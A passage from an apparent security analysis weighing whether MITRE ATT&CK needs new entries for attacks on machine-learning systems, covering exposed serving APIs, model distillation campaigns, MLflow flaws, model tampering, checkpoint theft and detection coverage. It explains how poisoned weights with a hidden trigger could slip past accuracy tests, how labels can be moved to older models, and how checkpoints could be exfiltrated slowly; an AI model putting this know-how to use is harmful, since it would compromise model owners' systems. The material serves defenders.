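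If the attacker is inside the network and has a stolen token, Valid Accounts covers the use of the token. The closest ATT&CK entry for the malicious model is probably Server Software Component, the parent of Web Shell. It covers attackers who install malicious extensions in server software to keep their access, and a model with its own Python code is close to being such an extension. MITRE could add model loads to that technique's detection advice without creating a new technique.

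### Is the problem only missing authentication?

An open management interface arguably has nothing to do with machine learning. Kroll, a consultancy, compared TorchServe's many open ports to early versions of Apache Tomcat, a Java web server that opened ports most of its users didn't need. Tomcat also has a manager through which administrators upload new applications, and a stranger who got into it could run code on the server, just as with TorchServe. ATT&CK covers such attacks without a separate technique for Tomcat.

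TorchServe's developers later fixed most of the problem with measures anyone would recommend for a web administration page, which is a strong objection to creating a technique for exposed serving interfaces. According to PyTorch's *Management API*, only programs on the same machine can reach the interface by default, each request needs a token, and loading models through it is off unless the operator turns it on. The mitigations listed under T1190 already include closing off services that should be internal, and ATT&CK's entry for External Remote Services adds strong authentication.

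Turning on authentication, though, may protect less than an operator expects. The vLLM developers warn that their API key covers only addresses that begin with "/v1". Without a key, anyone who can connect to the server can still run the model through other addresses or pause it for everybody. If the operator has left the server in development mode, one unprotected function can run arbitrary commands on the engine. The developers recommend putting a reverse proxy in front of vLLM. This is a server that passes on only approved types of request and can add its own login, rate limits and logging.

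In SGLang, if the operator set only the administrator's key, one function would reveal API keys and details of the server's encryption key file. A server could therefore be exposed even with authentication turned on. But incomplete access control is common in web software, so these examples are better reasons to improve the products and their instructions than to add to ATT&CK.

The objection is weaker once the attacker has a valid token. A login check tests whether someone may load a model, but not whether the model is safe. PyTorch's *Security Policy* warns that TorchServe still accepts models from any web address by default, even though it now requires a token. If an operator has turned on model loading, a thief with the token or an administrator misled about a model's source could load a malicious model. A list of approved sources might stop both, and the record of what the server loaded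 would help a defender discover the malicious model afterwards.

So the objection holds for how the attacker reaches the management function, but only partly for what the attacker does with it. T1190 lacks a log event and a control, and both would fit in an existing entry. TorchServe operators shouldn't wait for better defaults, because PyTorch no longer maintains the project and plans no further security patches.

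### Copying a model through ordinary requests

An attacker can also copy much of what a model does without touching the server's software or files, by sending it many questions and training another model to imitate the answers. Developers call this distillation and often do it with their own models. Whether it counts as theft depends on who is doing it and what the provider's terms allow, neither of which is visible in a single request.

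ATLAS has an entry for each part of this attack. AI Model Inference API Access (AML.T0040) covers attackers who reach a model through "legitimate access" to its serving API, which could mean a paid account. Extract AI Model (AML.T0024.002) covers collecting the model's answers and training a copy on them, and AI Intellectual Property Theft (AML.T0048.004) covers the harm to the owner. MITRE labels all three Realized, meaning attackers have used them, and lists no ATT&CK counterpart for any of them.

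The largest reported cases involve commercial language models. According to Fox News, Anthropic alleged that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) notes that OpenAI had made similar accusations. In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA issued a joint advisory in which, according to CyberScoop, they claimed that Chinese companies route millions of requests through different accounts and platforms.

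These are accusations by the companies affected and by a government that sees China as a rival in AI. People who accept them still disagree about how much the copying matters. Michael Kratsios, the White House official quoted by Axios, argued that the abilities of distilled models may not last. The think tank CNAS (2026) argued that Chinese developers lock in gains with each generation of American models they distil. Defenders will find it more useful to know how the requests were distributed.

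Anthropic's figures average about 670 exchanges per account. An enthusiastic customer could easily reach that, so a per-account limit strict enough to catch the campaign would annoy many real customers. The defender has to look for what the accounts have in common, such as payment details, network addresses, or sets of prompts that cover a subject too systematically for normal use. If the requests also pass through several platforms, no single provider may have all the records.

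T1190 is little help here. The attacker doesn't exploit a weakness or enter the provider's network. The server doesn't start a shell or open an unusual outbound connection, because the stolen information leaves in its normal answers. T1190's check for bursts of errors might flag a careless copier who kept hitting a usage limit, but it would also flag customers with badly written software. Patching and network segmentation don't address the problem.

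The better controls are checks on who opens an account, shared usage limits for linked accounts, and less detailed answers. Reducing detail works well for some models. If the bank's fraud model returns a score from 0 to 100, each answer can carry up to about 6.7 bits of information. A plain "allow" or "block" carries at most one bit, so someone trying to copy the model would generally need many more requests. A company that sells access to a language model can't reduce detail as much, because its customers pay for the answers.

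ATT&CK has a recent technique for querying public AI services, but it concerns attackers who use AI to research a target, so it would be a misleading label for copying the model. Other attacks that consist of ordinary requests fit ATT&CK better. In a case that PromptRiskDB calls LLM Jacking, criminals used stolen cloud credentials to sell access to language models, which could cost the victim up to $46,000 a day. ATT&CK's Valid Accounts technique describes that use of credentials well.

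Both catalogues would be useful if a thief stole the key that the bank's payment system uses and began copying the fraud model. The bank could use Valid Accounts to identify the stolen key and Extract AI Model to understand why someone was sending invented transactions. It could also detect the attack much more easily than Anthropic could, because only one system should ever send requests to its model, so a request from any other address would be enough to raise an alert.

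## Do generic techniques cover changing or copying model files?

An attacker with write access to the bank's model storage can change how its fraud model behaves, and one with read access can copy the model. ATT&CK has general techniques for altering and collecting stored data, so analysts could already record both attacks. How much those techniques help the bank depends on what the attacker changes and where the files are.

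The bank's MLflow server has a registry and an artifact store. The registry is a database that lists each model's versions and marks the one in production with a label, which MLflow calls an alias. The artifact store holds the model files.

### Recent flaws in MLflow

Attackers exploited at least two MLflow flaws in the summer of 2026. The more recent, CVE-2026-64849, let an attacker make an MLflow server send requests and then read the replies. The security company WatchTowr, quoted in SecurityWeek, warned that attackers were using the flaw to reach cloud metadata services and steal credentials. The attacks started within hours of the flaw receiving its CVE number. Version 3.10.0 of MLflow had added a protection against such requests, but attackers could bypass it, and every version before 3.15.0 has the flaw. On 19 August, CISA listed the flaw as exploited, according to the Canadian Centre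 for Cyber Security's *MLflow security advisory (AV26-832)* (2026).

An MLflow server often has permission to read and write the artifact store. An attacker who stole the server's credentials might be able to copy or overwrite models in cloud storage without accessing MLflow again.

CrowdSec's *MLflow Authentication Bypass (CVE-2026-2652)* (2026) describes the other flaw. Even with MLflow's login turned on, the server checked it on only some of its addresses, so someone who hadn't logged in could submit and cancel jobs, read their results and add false traces. Traces are records of what an AI application did, and teams use them to judge whether a model is working properly, so false ones could make a bad model look good.

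CrowdSec, a security company that pools attack data from its users, recorded 352 attack signals from 129 internet addresses over 17 days. It classed 79 per cent as attempts to take over infrastructure, 17 per cent as preparation for ransomware and 5 per cent as data theft, and concluded that the attackers wanted the machines rather than the models. This matches what happened in ShadowRay. But a first request to a job interface reveals little about what the attacker would do next, so the percentages are weak evidence about model theft.

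A third flaw is the most relevant to tampering. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-2651*, a record from Croatia's national computer emergency team, describes a missing permission check on large uploads that MLflow receives in several parts. Someone with an ordinary account could overwrite another user's artifacts. The record rates the flaw's severity at 9.0 and lists poisoned models and malicious code among the possible results, but it doesn't describe an attack. MLflow's developers fixed the flaw in version 3.10.0.

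*CVE-2026-2033* (2026), published by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a bug in how MLflow handled artifact file paths. An unauthenticated attacker could use it to run code on the server.

Exploit Public-Facing Application (T1190) describes how an attacker would get into an internet-facing server through most of these flaws, and its advice on patching and restricting access is sound. It fits the upload flaw less well, because that attacker already has an account. T1190 also covers only initial access, and the bank needs to know what an intruder might do to its models as well.

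### Three ways to change a model

An attacker with write access could hide code in a model file, alter the model's weights, or move the production label to a different version without changing any files. The table lists the closest entries for each.

| What the attacker changes | Result | Closest ATT&CK entries | Closest ATLAS entries | Where a defender would see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code hidden in the model file | The code runs when someone loads the model | Implant Internal Image; Taint Shared Content | Embed Malware; Unsafe AI Artifacts | Changed file; programs and connections that start on loading |
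| The model's weights | Wrong answers, perhaps only for chosen inputs | Stored Data Manipulation | Poison AI Model | Changed file; storage log |
| The production label | The server loads a different version | Stored Data Manipulation, loosely | Container Registry, loosely | Registry's record of who moved the label |

Some model formats, including pickle, can contain executable code as well as weights. MITRE notes in ATLAS that a model with embedded malware may still work as expected, so it could pass the bank's accuracy tests.

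MITRE's *Implant Internal Image* (2019) describes a technique that closely resembles this attack. The attacker plants malicious code in a container or cloud machine image in the victim's own registry, and the victim's systems run it when they next fetch the latest image. MITRE recommends checking images for changes, accepting only signed images and limiting who can create or modify them. These measures would also suit a model registry.

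The detection advice also applies well to models. In MITRE's *Detection Strategy for T1525* (2025), a defender looks for a new image version from an unrecognised user, followed soon by its deployment. On MLflow, the unrecognised user would be a better clue than the quick deployment, because a normal pipeline may also deploy a new model within minutes.

However, the technique applies only to container and cloud machine images. If the bank packages its fraud model inside a container image, the technique covers tampering with that image, but it doesn't cover tampering with a model stored as a separate file in MLflow.

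ATT&CK's Taint Shared Content (T1080) can fill much of this gap. It covers attackers who add malicious content to shared storage and wait for the first victim's colleagues to open it. This fits the case of a data scientist loading a tampered model on a laptop well, although a defender reading about shared drives might not think of a model registry.

Supply Chain Compromise (T1195) is less suitable. It covers attackers who alter a product before the final customer receives it, so it would fit a tampered model that the bank downloaded from Hugging Face. It doesn't fit an attacker who changes a model in the bank's own registry, because T1195 is an initial access technique and that attacker already has access to the bank's systems.

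ATLAS is less consistent on this point. Its AI Supply Chain Compromise technique is also about initial access, and its entry for models covers models from an external source. But Container Registry, another entry under the same technique, covers an attacker who overwrites an image in the victim's own registry. An analyst could reasonably apply the same reasoning to MLflow, though ATLAS's wording leaves this unclear.

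One useful control in ATLAS that ATT&CK doesn't list under Implant Internal Image is scanning pickle files for calls that could run code or open connections. According to ATLAS, attackers may deliberately damage a file, so a scanner has to work on models it can't fully load.

An attacker can edit a model's weights directly or train the model further on misleading examples, without putting a malicious program in the file. For example, the attacker might train the fraud model to approve any payment to one particular merchant.

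The approval gate could easily miss this. If the bank tests the model on 100,000 payments and only five go to that merchant, getting all five wrong lowers the model's accuracy by 0.005 percentage points.

The purpose of changing a model file fits Stored Data Manipulation very well. MITRE's *Data Manipulation* (2020) covers changes to stored data meant to "influence external outcomes". One of its examples is APT38, a group that altered database records of transactions on SWIFT, the interbank payment network. Changing a fraud model so that it approves stolen payments has much the same aim.

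The detection advice fits less well. MITRE's three analytics cover Windows, Linux and macOS, and look for programs changing files they wouldn't normally change, such as a database being edited by something other than the database software. None of them covers cloud storage, where most of the bank's models are kept. If an attacker used MLflow's upload flaw, the change would also come from MLflow's own process, which is supposed to write those files.

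Unauthorized changes are much simpler to detect in a registered model than in databases and office documents, which change all day, so someone has to decide which changes look wrong. A registered model version should never change. When the bank registers a model, it could record a hash of each file, which is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file does. It could then refuse to load a model whose hash no longer matched. Many cloud storage services can also keep old versions or block overwriting.

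MITRE's mitigations for Stored Data Manipulation are encryption, backups and tighter file permissions. Permissions would help, and so would a backup if the bank knew which copy was good. Encryption would do little against an attacker who writes through MLflow or with stolen credentials, because the storage service encrypts the attacker's file like any other. The list doesn't include hashes or signatures, even though MITRE recommends signing under Implant Internal Image.

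Suppose the bank replaced version 12 of its fraud model with version 13 in production because version 12 missed a common scam. An attacker who can edit the registry moves the production label back to version 12. The next time the server restarts, it loads a model that is approved and correctly signed but known to miss the scam.

None of the model entries describes this well. Manipulate AI Model, the ATLAS technique that includes poisoned weights and embedded malware, requires a change to the model or something bundled with it. Container Registry is closer because it includes overwriting an existing name or tag, but only with a manipulated image supplied by the attacker. Stored Data Manipulation covers the change in principle, since the label is a database record, but its analytic would miss the change because MLflow makes it through its normal database connection.

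The useful record is the registry's log of who moved the label and when, if the operator keeps one. The bank loads so few models that an analyst could compare every change with the approval records. The bank could also let only the deployment pipeline move the label, or have the serving system request an approved hash instead of whichever version the label points to.

### What signatures and provenance records detect

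To sign a model, the bank hashes the file and uses a secret key to produce a signature for the hash. A serving system with the matching public key can check that the file is the one the bank signed. If the bank signs after the approval gate and checks the signature every time it loads a model, it will catch code or weights that an attacker changed after signing. It won't catch a label moved to an older model, because that model's signature is still valid.

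A signature check also won't catch tampering that happened before signing. In the SolarWinds attack, malware called SUNSPOT replaced a source file just before the company's build system compiled it, and SolarWinds signed the resulting software. MITRE lists SUNSPOT under Stored Data Manipulation. On the bank's cluster, an attacker could similarly alter a checkpoint just before a training job resumed from it. The pipeline would then finish training and give the compromised model a valid signature.

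Provenance records can help with this because they cover how a model was made as well as the finished file. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) proposes such a system, developed at Intel Labs and unrelated to MITRE's ATLAS. Each stage produces an authenticated record of its inputs, software and outputs. If someone swapped a checkpoint between two stages, the hash of the second stage's input would not match that of the first stage's output. A verifier could also notice that a stage was missing, out of order or run by the wrong operator.

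The paper distinguishes this from signing alone, which it describes as necessary but not a way to trace a model's history. It also notes that experiment trackers such as Weights & Biases usually keep unauthenticated records. MLflow's run records have a similar weakness.

Atlas relies partly on trusted hardware, which isolates a computation from the rest of the machine and can prove which software ran. This makes it harder for the operator of a rented cluster to fake a record. Spoczynski and colleagues cite tests in which similar hardware slowed work with language models by less than 10 per cent, which may be tolerable. Their own prototype covered the fine-tuning (further training) of two fairly small language models, so it doesn't show how well the approach would work for a large company with hundreds of pipelines.

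All of these checks depend on the signer. Spoczynski and colleagues assume that the attacker is trying to get a legitimate signature for a tampered model, but also that the signing keys and the service that issues the records are secure. If an attacker steals the bank's key, or takes over a pipeline that has permission to use it, the tampered model gets a valid signature and the serving system accepts it.

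The bank would still have some ways to find out. If it kept a log of every signature in a system that the pipeline couldn't edit, it might find one that matched no known training run. It could also use separate keys for training, testing and deployment, so that a thief with only one of them would leave a gap in the record. An attacker who controls the training job is harder to catch. The provenance record could then be completely accurate, because that job did produce the model. The bank would have to find the problem in the training code, the data or the model's behaviour. ATLAS recommends testing models for hidden triggers, but a tester who doesn't know the trigger may not find it.

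### Does tampering need its own technique?

Of MITRE's six factors, objective separates the three forms most clearly. Hidden code gives the attacker control of a machine, whereas altered weights and a moved label change a business decision. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, makes much the same division but classifies attacks by technical method, treating code injection and model poisoning as separate attacks.

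They also cite the taxonomy from NIST, the US standards agency, as an example of what can go wrong with finer categories. It divides attacks by the type of AI system and the attacker's objective, so model poisoning has three identifiers. Yet it has no counterpart to their entry for code injection.

The attacker's actions and requirements are similar in all three forms, since each requires write access to the registry or the artifact store. ATLAS lists four forms of Manipulate AI Model, and only Embed Malware is labeled Realized. The other three, including Poison AI Model, are only labeled Demonstrated, so MITRE has not recorded attackers using them.

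This lack of incidents shouldn't decide the matter, because MITRE lists no procedures under Implant Internal Image. Detection and mitigation are more important. A defender would use the registry's log, the storage log and a hash to detect tampering, and signing and narrow write permissions to prevent it. Apart from the hash of a fixed model version, these measures closely resemble the advice for container images.

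The factors therefore favour extending existing entries. MITRE could extend Implant Internal Image to models in an internal registry, which would cover hidden code. It could add cloud storage, model registries and signing to Stored Data Manipulation, which would cover altered weights and moved labels. A single new technique for model tampering would put all the advice in one place, but it would combine attacks with different objectives, which ATT&CK normally keeps apart, and repeat most of what MITRE already recommends for images.

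### Copying a checkpoint

Three ATT&CK techniques could cover the theft of a checkpoint, depending on where the thief finds it. Data from Cloud Storage (T1530) applies if the file is in Amazon's or Google's object storage, and Data from Local System (T1005) applies if it is on the training machine's disk. Data from Information Repositories (T1213) is about tools for sharing information within an organisation, such as SharePoint and Confluence, and could plausibly cover downloading the model through MLflow.

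ATLAS covers what the thief takes in AI Artifact Collection (AML.T0035), an entry for models, datasets and records of how a model was used, wherever they are kept. The entry makes it clearer what the bank has lost, but its short description does not include a way to recognise the theft. ATLAS also has its own versions of T1213 and T1005, which refer to the ATT&CK entries.

MITRE's *Data from Cloud Storage* (2019) is the most useful of these for the bank. It advises checking permissions regularly, allowing access only to the people and services that need it, and accepting connections only from expected IP addresses. It also recommends temporary access tokens and encryption with keys that the owner can replace. Restricting IP addresses could stop a thief who has valid stolen credentials but connects from outside the bank.

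There is a good case that generic techniques are enough to describe copying model files. Someone stealing a model reads a file in the same way as someone stealing medical records, and the same storage log records it. If MITRE created an entry for every kind of valuable file, it would have separate entries for drug formulas, film scripts and customer lists, all with nearly identical advice.

The analytic is weaker than the mitigations. For cloud infrastructure, MITRE tells defenders to look for a spike in object access by a new user or role, followed by a transfer to an external address. A thief who steals the training job's credentials isn't using a new role, and may not cause a spike either, because a job that resumes from a 200-file checkpoint reads all 200 files, just as the thief would.

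The technique also covers a wide range of thefts. *Data from cloud storage*, a guide from the security company Red Canary, describes stealing credentials as attackers' most common aim in cloud storage. Credentials may take up only a few hundred bytes, so a defender protecting them has little reason to measure how much data leaves the network. When the target is a large checkpoint, that measurement gives the defender an extra chance to catch the thief.

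### How long does a terabyte take?

Copying a one-terabyte checkpoint takes about 2 hours and 13 minutes at one gigabit per second, and a little over nine days at 10 megabits per second. If the bank limited transfers from its training cluster to unapproved destinations to the slower rate, its staff would have days instead of hours to notice the copying.

MITRE doesn't list such a limit under Data from Cloud Storage. Its analytics for OneDrive and Google Drive do check for downloads of many files or large amounts of data, so adding download volume to the advice on cloud infrastructure would be a modest change. ATLAS recommends limiting how many requests users send to an AI service, but that wouldn't slow someone copying the model file itself.

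Nine days is an upper estimate because the thief may not need the whole checkpoint. With one common training method, a checkpoint holds about 14 bytes for each weight, of which two are needed to run the model and the rest are used to resume training. If the thief could extract only the data needed to run the model, a terabyte would shrink to about 143 gigabytes, which would take 32 hours to transfer at the slower rate.

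A patient thief could also send the data in small pieces, which ATT&CK covers under Data Transfer Size Limits (T1030). To detect this, the bank would need to track the total sent to each destination over weeks, not just the transfer speed at any moment. Someone with suitable permissions might instead copy the checkpoint to another account with the same cloud provider, so it would never pass through the bank's network. ATT&CK covers this under Transfer Data to Cloud Account (T1537). A limit at the network's edge wouldn't stop this, so the bank would also have to restrict which accounts could receive its files.

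Volume limits are least useful for small models. If the bank's fraud model takes up 200 megabytes, a thief could copy it in less than three minutes even at 10 megabits per second, and the transfer wouldn't stand out from ordinary downloads. A list of permitted readers is a better control for a model this small. If only the training job, the deployment pipeline and a backup service need to read it, the bank could raise an alert whenever any other account does. MITRE already recommends restricting access this way, although the alert wouldn't catch a thief using one of those three accounts.

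### A list organised around the weights

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from the American research organisation RAND, Nevo, Lahav and colleagues list 38 ways someone might steal the weights of advanced AI models. Unlike ATT&CK, the report starts with a specific target and works out how it could be attacked. Its list includes stolen credentials and malicious code, but also physical access to machines, compromised suppliers, and the bribery or coercion of staff.

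Their recommendations follow from how valuable the weights are and how few people need them. They advise companies to keep all copies on a small number of closely monitored systems, reduce the number of people with access, and harden the interfaces through which employees use the models. A security team could apply every restriction in Data from Cloud Storage to one folder and still have forgotten copies elsewhere. A team that starts from the weights instead of the technique is more likely to notice those copies.

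The same list gives little support for a single ATT&CK technique called "steal model weights". A thief could get the weights by guessing a password or removing a disk from a server, and defenders need different evidence and controls to stop each method. ATT&CK already covers many of the digital methods under separate techniques. An organisation can use RAND's list to decide what to protect and ATT&CK to work out how an intruder might reach it.

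ATT&CK sometimes divides techniques by what the attacker reads. Data from Information Repositories has sub-techniques for code repositories and customer-management software, among others, so MITRE could add one for model registries that is consistent with the existing ones. But an attacker can often bypass the registry and copy the files from cloud storage, and an analyst would then have to use a different technique for the same loss.

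### Does checkpoint access need its own technique?

The six factors support a new entry for copying model files less than they support one for tampering. The thief aims to collect data, does so through an ordinary read, and needs only permission to read the file. The storage log is the main evidence in every case. The file's size and a short list of accounts that read it can make detection easier, but using them means tuning an existing analytic rather than adding a new kind of monitoring.

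There is also little evidence of use. ATLAS labels AI Artifact Collection as Realized, but its ShadowRay record, which includes that technique, contains no direct evidence that attackers took a model. Later accounts can overstate such evidence. *Towards Secure MLOps* says the ShadowRay attackers stole more than $1 billion worth of data, but Oligo Security's figure of almost a billion dollars was for the machines and computing power. MITRE could accept circumstantial evidence instead, as with data theft from containers, if someone supplied it.

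Volume limits do add a mitigation, at least for large models. MITRE could add them to Data from Cloud Storage, with checkpoints as an example, and mention model registries under Data from Information Repositories. That would give defenders nearly everything a separate technique could offer. If one of the techniques MITRE added in version 20 covers model theft, the same advice would belong there instead.

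## Would more specific entries improve detection and controls?

A new ATT&CK entry for job submission would protect the bank only if the bank or its detection vendor collected the scheduler's records, wrote a rule to identify malicious jobs and kept that rule working. Research on existing ATT&CK entries shows that this often doesn't happen.

### Techniques without rules

*How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (Virkud, Inam and colleagues, 2024) examined the detection rules in three commercial products, Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic. A detection rule is a search that raises an alert when certain events appear in a log, and vendors usually tag each rule with the ATT&CK technique it is meant to catch. The study compared the rules as they stood in October 2022 with the 191 techniques in version 11 of ATT&CK, and counted a technique as covered if at least one rule had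 its tag.

Carbon Black's rules covered 55 per cent of the techniques, Splunk's 52 per cent and Elastic's 48 per cent. But an analyst would rarely follow up alerts from some of these rules. When the researchers kept only the rules that the vendor rated high risk or above, Splunk's coverage fell to 25 per cent and Elastic's to 26 per cent. Carbon Black's rules had no risk scores.

Fifty-three techniques had no rule in any of the three products, even though all of them had ATT&CK entries, so an entry alone was not enough to make vendors write a rule. Three of the researchers read the entries and inferred likely reasons for the missing rules, sometimes more than one per technique. The table compares these reasons with what a more specific entry could change.

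| Likely reason for the missing rule | Techniques | Could a more specific entry help? |
|---|---|---|
| The suggested detection works poorly | 21 | Only if it came with a better signal |
| The attack targets systems other than endpoints, such as cloud servers | 13 | Not in a product that doesn't collect those systems' logs |
| Detection depends on the customer's own applications | 9 | Partly, by telling customers what to record |
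| The detection advice is too vague | 9 | Yes, if the new advice was precise |
| The attack happens on somebody else's platform | 8 | No |
| Detection requires linking a chain of events | 4 | Only if the product can link them |

For 14 of the 21 techniques in the first row, MITRE warned that its own suggested detection would be ineffective. A vendor could still write rules for them and report higher coverage, but its customers would get more false alarms. Virkud and colleagues therefore doubt that anyone should aim to cover the whole catalogue.

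Two of these reasons would also apply to Ray. A product that monitors office computers may not be installed on a training cluster. Even if it is, the best signs of a malicious job depend on who normally submits jobs at the bank and from where, which a vendor can't know in advance. A new entry could include advice to record this information, but somebody at the bank would still have to do it.

The study is partly out of date because MITRE rewrote ATT&CK's detection advice in version 18, and fewer entries may be too vague today. The results show that many named techniques had no rules. The study also left out sub-techniques because vendors did not commonly tag them in 2022, so it can't show whether narrower entries get better rules than broad ones.

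### Different labels for the same attack

Virkud and colleagues also checked whether vendors agreed on their labels. The rules named 191 malicious programs, attacker groups and vulnerabilities, of which 37 appeared in the rules of at least two products and nine in all three. Agreement on the nine was generally poor. Some of the differences are harmless, because one vendor may look for how malware arrives and another for how it contacts its operator. But the researchers also found rules that detected overlapping behaviour but were labelled with different techniques, and considered the labels equally valid.

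One event can fit several ATT&CK entries. For example, a Splunk rule detects PowerShell, a Windows scripting tool, when it is started by one of several programs that attackers use to spread through a network. The rule has six technique tags because the right label depends on which program started PowerShell and why.

Analysts can already disagree about how to label a malicious Ray job, because Exploit Public-Facing Application (T1190), External Remote Services, Software Deployment Tools and Container Administration Command are all defensible in some circumstances. A job-submission technique would reduce the disagreement if its definition made clear that analysts should use it whenever an attacker submits work to a scheduler. A loosely defined technique would give them another option to disagree about.

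The study also contains some evidence for more specific entries. Vendors' risk scores for their own rules varied widely within a single technique, probably because a technique can include both routine and alarming behaviour. An analyst who sees only the technique's name on an alert so learns little about how urgent it is. With an alert labelled "job submission", the analyst would at least know which system to check.

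### What coverage leaves out

Many security teams show their coverage on a heatmap, a chart of ATT&CK in which a technique turns green if they have a rule for it, even if the rule is very narrow. For example, one Elastic rule looks for email traffic on port 26, an unusual port that a particular malware family uses. Elastic tags the rule as Exfiltration Over Alternative Protocol, a technique that attackers could carry out with many other ports and protocols.

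*Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026) describes how the Center for Threat-Informed Defense now tries to measure how much detection coverage a green square represents. The Center divides a technique into implementations, which are ways of carrying it out that differ in what the attacker has to do to the system. For example, attackers can create a scheduled task on Windows using PowerShell, the command-line program schtasks.exe, a task definition file or edits to the Registry, the database of Windows settings. The result is the same, but a rule that looks for schtasks.exe would miss an attacker who edited the Registry.

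Implementation coverage is the share of a technique's known implementations that a team's rules can detect. If the rules detect two of eight, coverage is 2/8, although a heatmap would show the technique as green. The figure depends on which implementations are listed. The Center compiled its list from ATT&CK's procedures and from Atomic Red Team, a public collection of small tests that imitate attacks, so a method missing from both sources would not lower a team's coverage.

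The Center's other measure, detection quality, has two parts. Robustness is how hard it is for an attacker to avoid the signal a rule relies on. Precision is how well that signal separates attacks from normal work. A rule that matches the filename of a known miner is precise but not robust, since the attacker can rename the file. A rule that flags any new Python process on a Ray cluster is hard to avoid if the attacker wants to run Python, but it is very imprecise.

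The Center has built a calculator that applies both measures to rules written in Sigma, an open format that works with many vendors' products. Sigma's public collection has more than 3,000 rules. The calculator identifies the log fields a rule uses, looks up a standard score for each field and works out which implementations those fields would reveal.

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense tried this approach on 144 Sigma rules for Windows security logs and found that the rules' ATT&CK tags did not show the depth or quality of coverage. It then looked at the methods of Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group that tends to use tools already on its victims' computers, and found that high technique coverage could hide missing implementations and weak rules.

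These results are about Windows, and the calculator isn't ready for the bank's cluster because its field-level data covers Windows security events and Sysmon, a Microsoft logging tool, while Ray usually runs on Linux. Standard scores would also need adjusting. Starting a shell is suspicious on a serving machine but normal on a training cluster, so the same field should have a different precision score on each.

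The idea is still useful for judging a job-submission entry. Sending a program through Ray's Jobs API and through Ray Client might count as two implementations. If the bank wrote a rule that read only the Jobs API's records, it could truthfully tag the rule with the new technique, but the rule would cover only one of the two implementations.

The same reasoning gives the best argument for a separate entry. A bank with good T1190 rules for its web servers has a green square, even if none of those rules would detect a job submitted to Ray by a stranger. With a separate technique, the square for job submission would be red until somebody wrote a rule for it. A finer catalogue can make a missing rule harder to overlook, although it can't show whether an existing rule is any good.

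### Behaviour that looks normal

A malicious Ray job is close to what the Center for Threat-Informed Defense calls an ambiguous technique, one in which the observable activity isn't enough to tell whether the intent is malicious. The Center has studied how to choose logs for such techniques, looking for the smallest set that contains the details needed to judge intent and is good enough to be worth collecting.

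To rank the candidates, the Center scores each log source on six properties. Three mostly depend on the log itself:

- how rich and precise its data is
- how much volume it produces
- how soon events appear in it

The others depend on what the defender wants to detect:

- how hard the signal is to evade
- how many implementations the log can reveal
- how much context it gives about intent

Cost is a separate consideration because it varies so much between organisations.

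Ray's job history would score well for precision but badly for context. The Kubernetes audit log would do better on context because it records the account. An operator who assessed the two sources against the six properties would probably decide to keep both, and wouldn't need a new ATT&CK entry to do so.

The Center also found that scoring logs for one technique at a time did not reflect how attackers work, so it began scoring them for groups of techniques that serve the same purpose, such as abusing stolen credentials. For the bank, a token used from a new address, an unfamiliar job and a large outbound transfer would each be weak evidence of an attack, but together they would justify an urgent alert.

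Dividing the catalogue further may have limited benefit, since the defender then has to group the separate steps again. A job-submission entry could still be useful, because the bank can't include a step in the group if nobody has thought to look for it. The existing entries could lead the bank to look for the stolen token and the transfer but miss the job.

Companies including Citigroup, CrowdStrike and Microsoft helped test the scoring method. When the Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) released this work in February, it was still asking users to try the method and report how their false positives, workload and missed detections changed. Those figures would show whether better guidance leads to better detection.

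### Why deployed rules fail

More recent data suggests that many teams have a more basic problem than labels. Markovic (2026), in *Threat detection dashboards are masking security coverage gaps*, reports that the security company Conifers assessed 14,652 of its customers' detections and found that, in the average organisation, 47 per cent needed attention.

Some rules had faulty logic and could never fire. Others searched the wrong table or relied on a log that had stopped arriving. Duplicate rules added work but no coverage, and some rules were so noisy that analysts had learned to ignore them. The customers' dashboards still showed all of these rules as deployed.

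Conifers also estimated that the average organisation had reliable protection against 64 per cent of the ATT&CK techniques relevant to it. This figure isn't comparable with the lower coverage that Virkud and colleagues found. They compared one product's rules with the whole catalogue, whereas Conifers counted all of an organisation's tools and only the techniques relevant to it.

The sample is one vendor's customers, and Conifers argues for more AI in detection as the solution, so its figures call for some caution. But the types of failure are familiar, and adding a technique to ATT&CK would not directly fix any of them. If the bank wrote a rule for malicious Ray jobs and an upgrade then changed the format of Ray's logs, the rule would stop working, but the heatmap would still show the technique as covered.

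An entry that names the required log could help indirectly, because anyone checking the rule would know which data to expect. ATT&CK's detection strategies already include this information for other techniques. Job submission would need a new strategy or an addition to an existing one.

### What the specific entries in ATLAS have delivered

ATLAS offers a partial test of the argument for more specific entries, since it has had specific names for attacks on AI for years. The Center has worked with MITRE to expand it since 2024. By the April 2026 update, their project had added or revised more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, more than 20 case studies and more than 10 mitigations.

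The Center's account of that work mentions no detection analytics. In February, *A Threat-Informed Community is Necessary for Defense to Function* (Sundar, 2026) had listed identifying data sources, analytics and detections for attacks on AI systems among the Center's plans for the year, so specific names evidently came well before specific detection advice.

ATLAS's guidance is better on controls than on detection. Its advice to scan pickle files is as specific as anything in ATT&CK, although its advice to limit users' requests leaves the operator to work out the limit. Like ATT&CK, ATLAS offers controls to choose from and doesn't set a minimum that every operator must meet.

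MITRE's D3FEND could in principle fill some of these gaps. It connects attacks to defences through the digital objects that both affect, such as files or processes. D3FEND calls these objects artifacts, a broader use of the term than MLflow's. If an attack alters a certain kind of file and a defence checks that kind of file, D3FEND can infer that the defence is relevant.

The inference fails if nobody has entered the objects. MITRE's *LLM Prompt Injection*, the D3FEND page for the ATLAS technique, fully defines the attack but lists no artifacts or defences, and invites readers to contribute some. Prompt injection is among the best-known attacks on AI, so more obscure techniques may not be connected to defences quickly.

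Some published criticism of ATLAS is about missing entries. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) rates its coverage of the AI lifecycle and of supply chains as partial. The report also says that ATLAS doesn't cover systems in which several AI agents work together or use tools, but ATLAS has gained many entries on agents since then. The same comparison gives Cisco's own framework full marks on every dimension.

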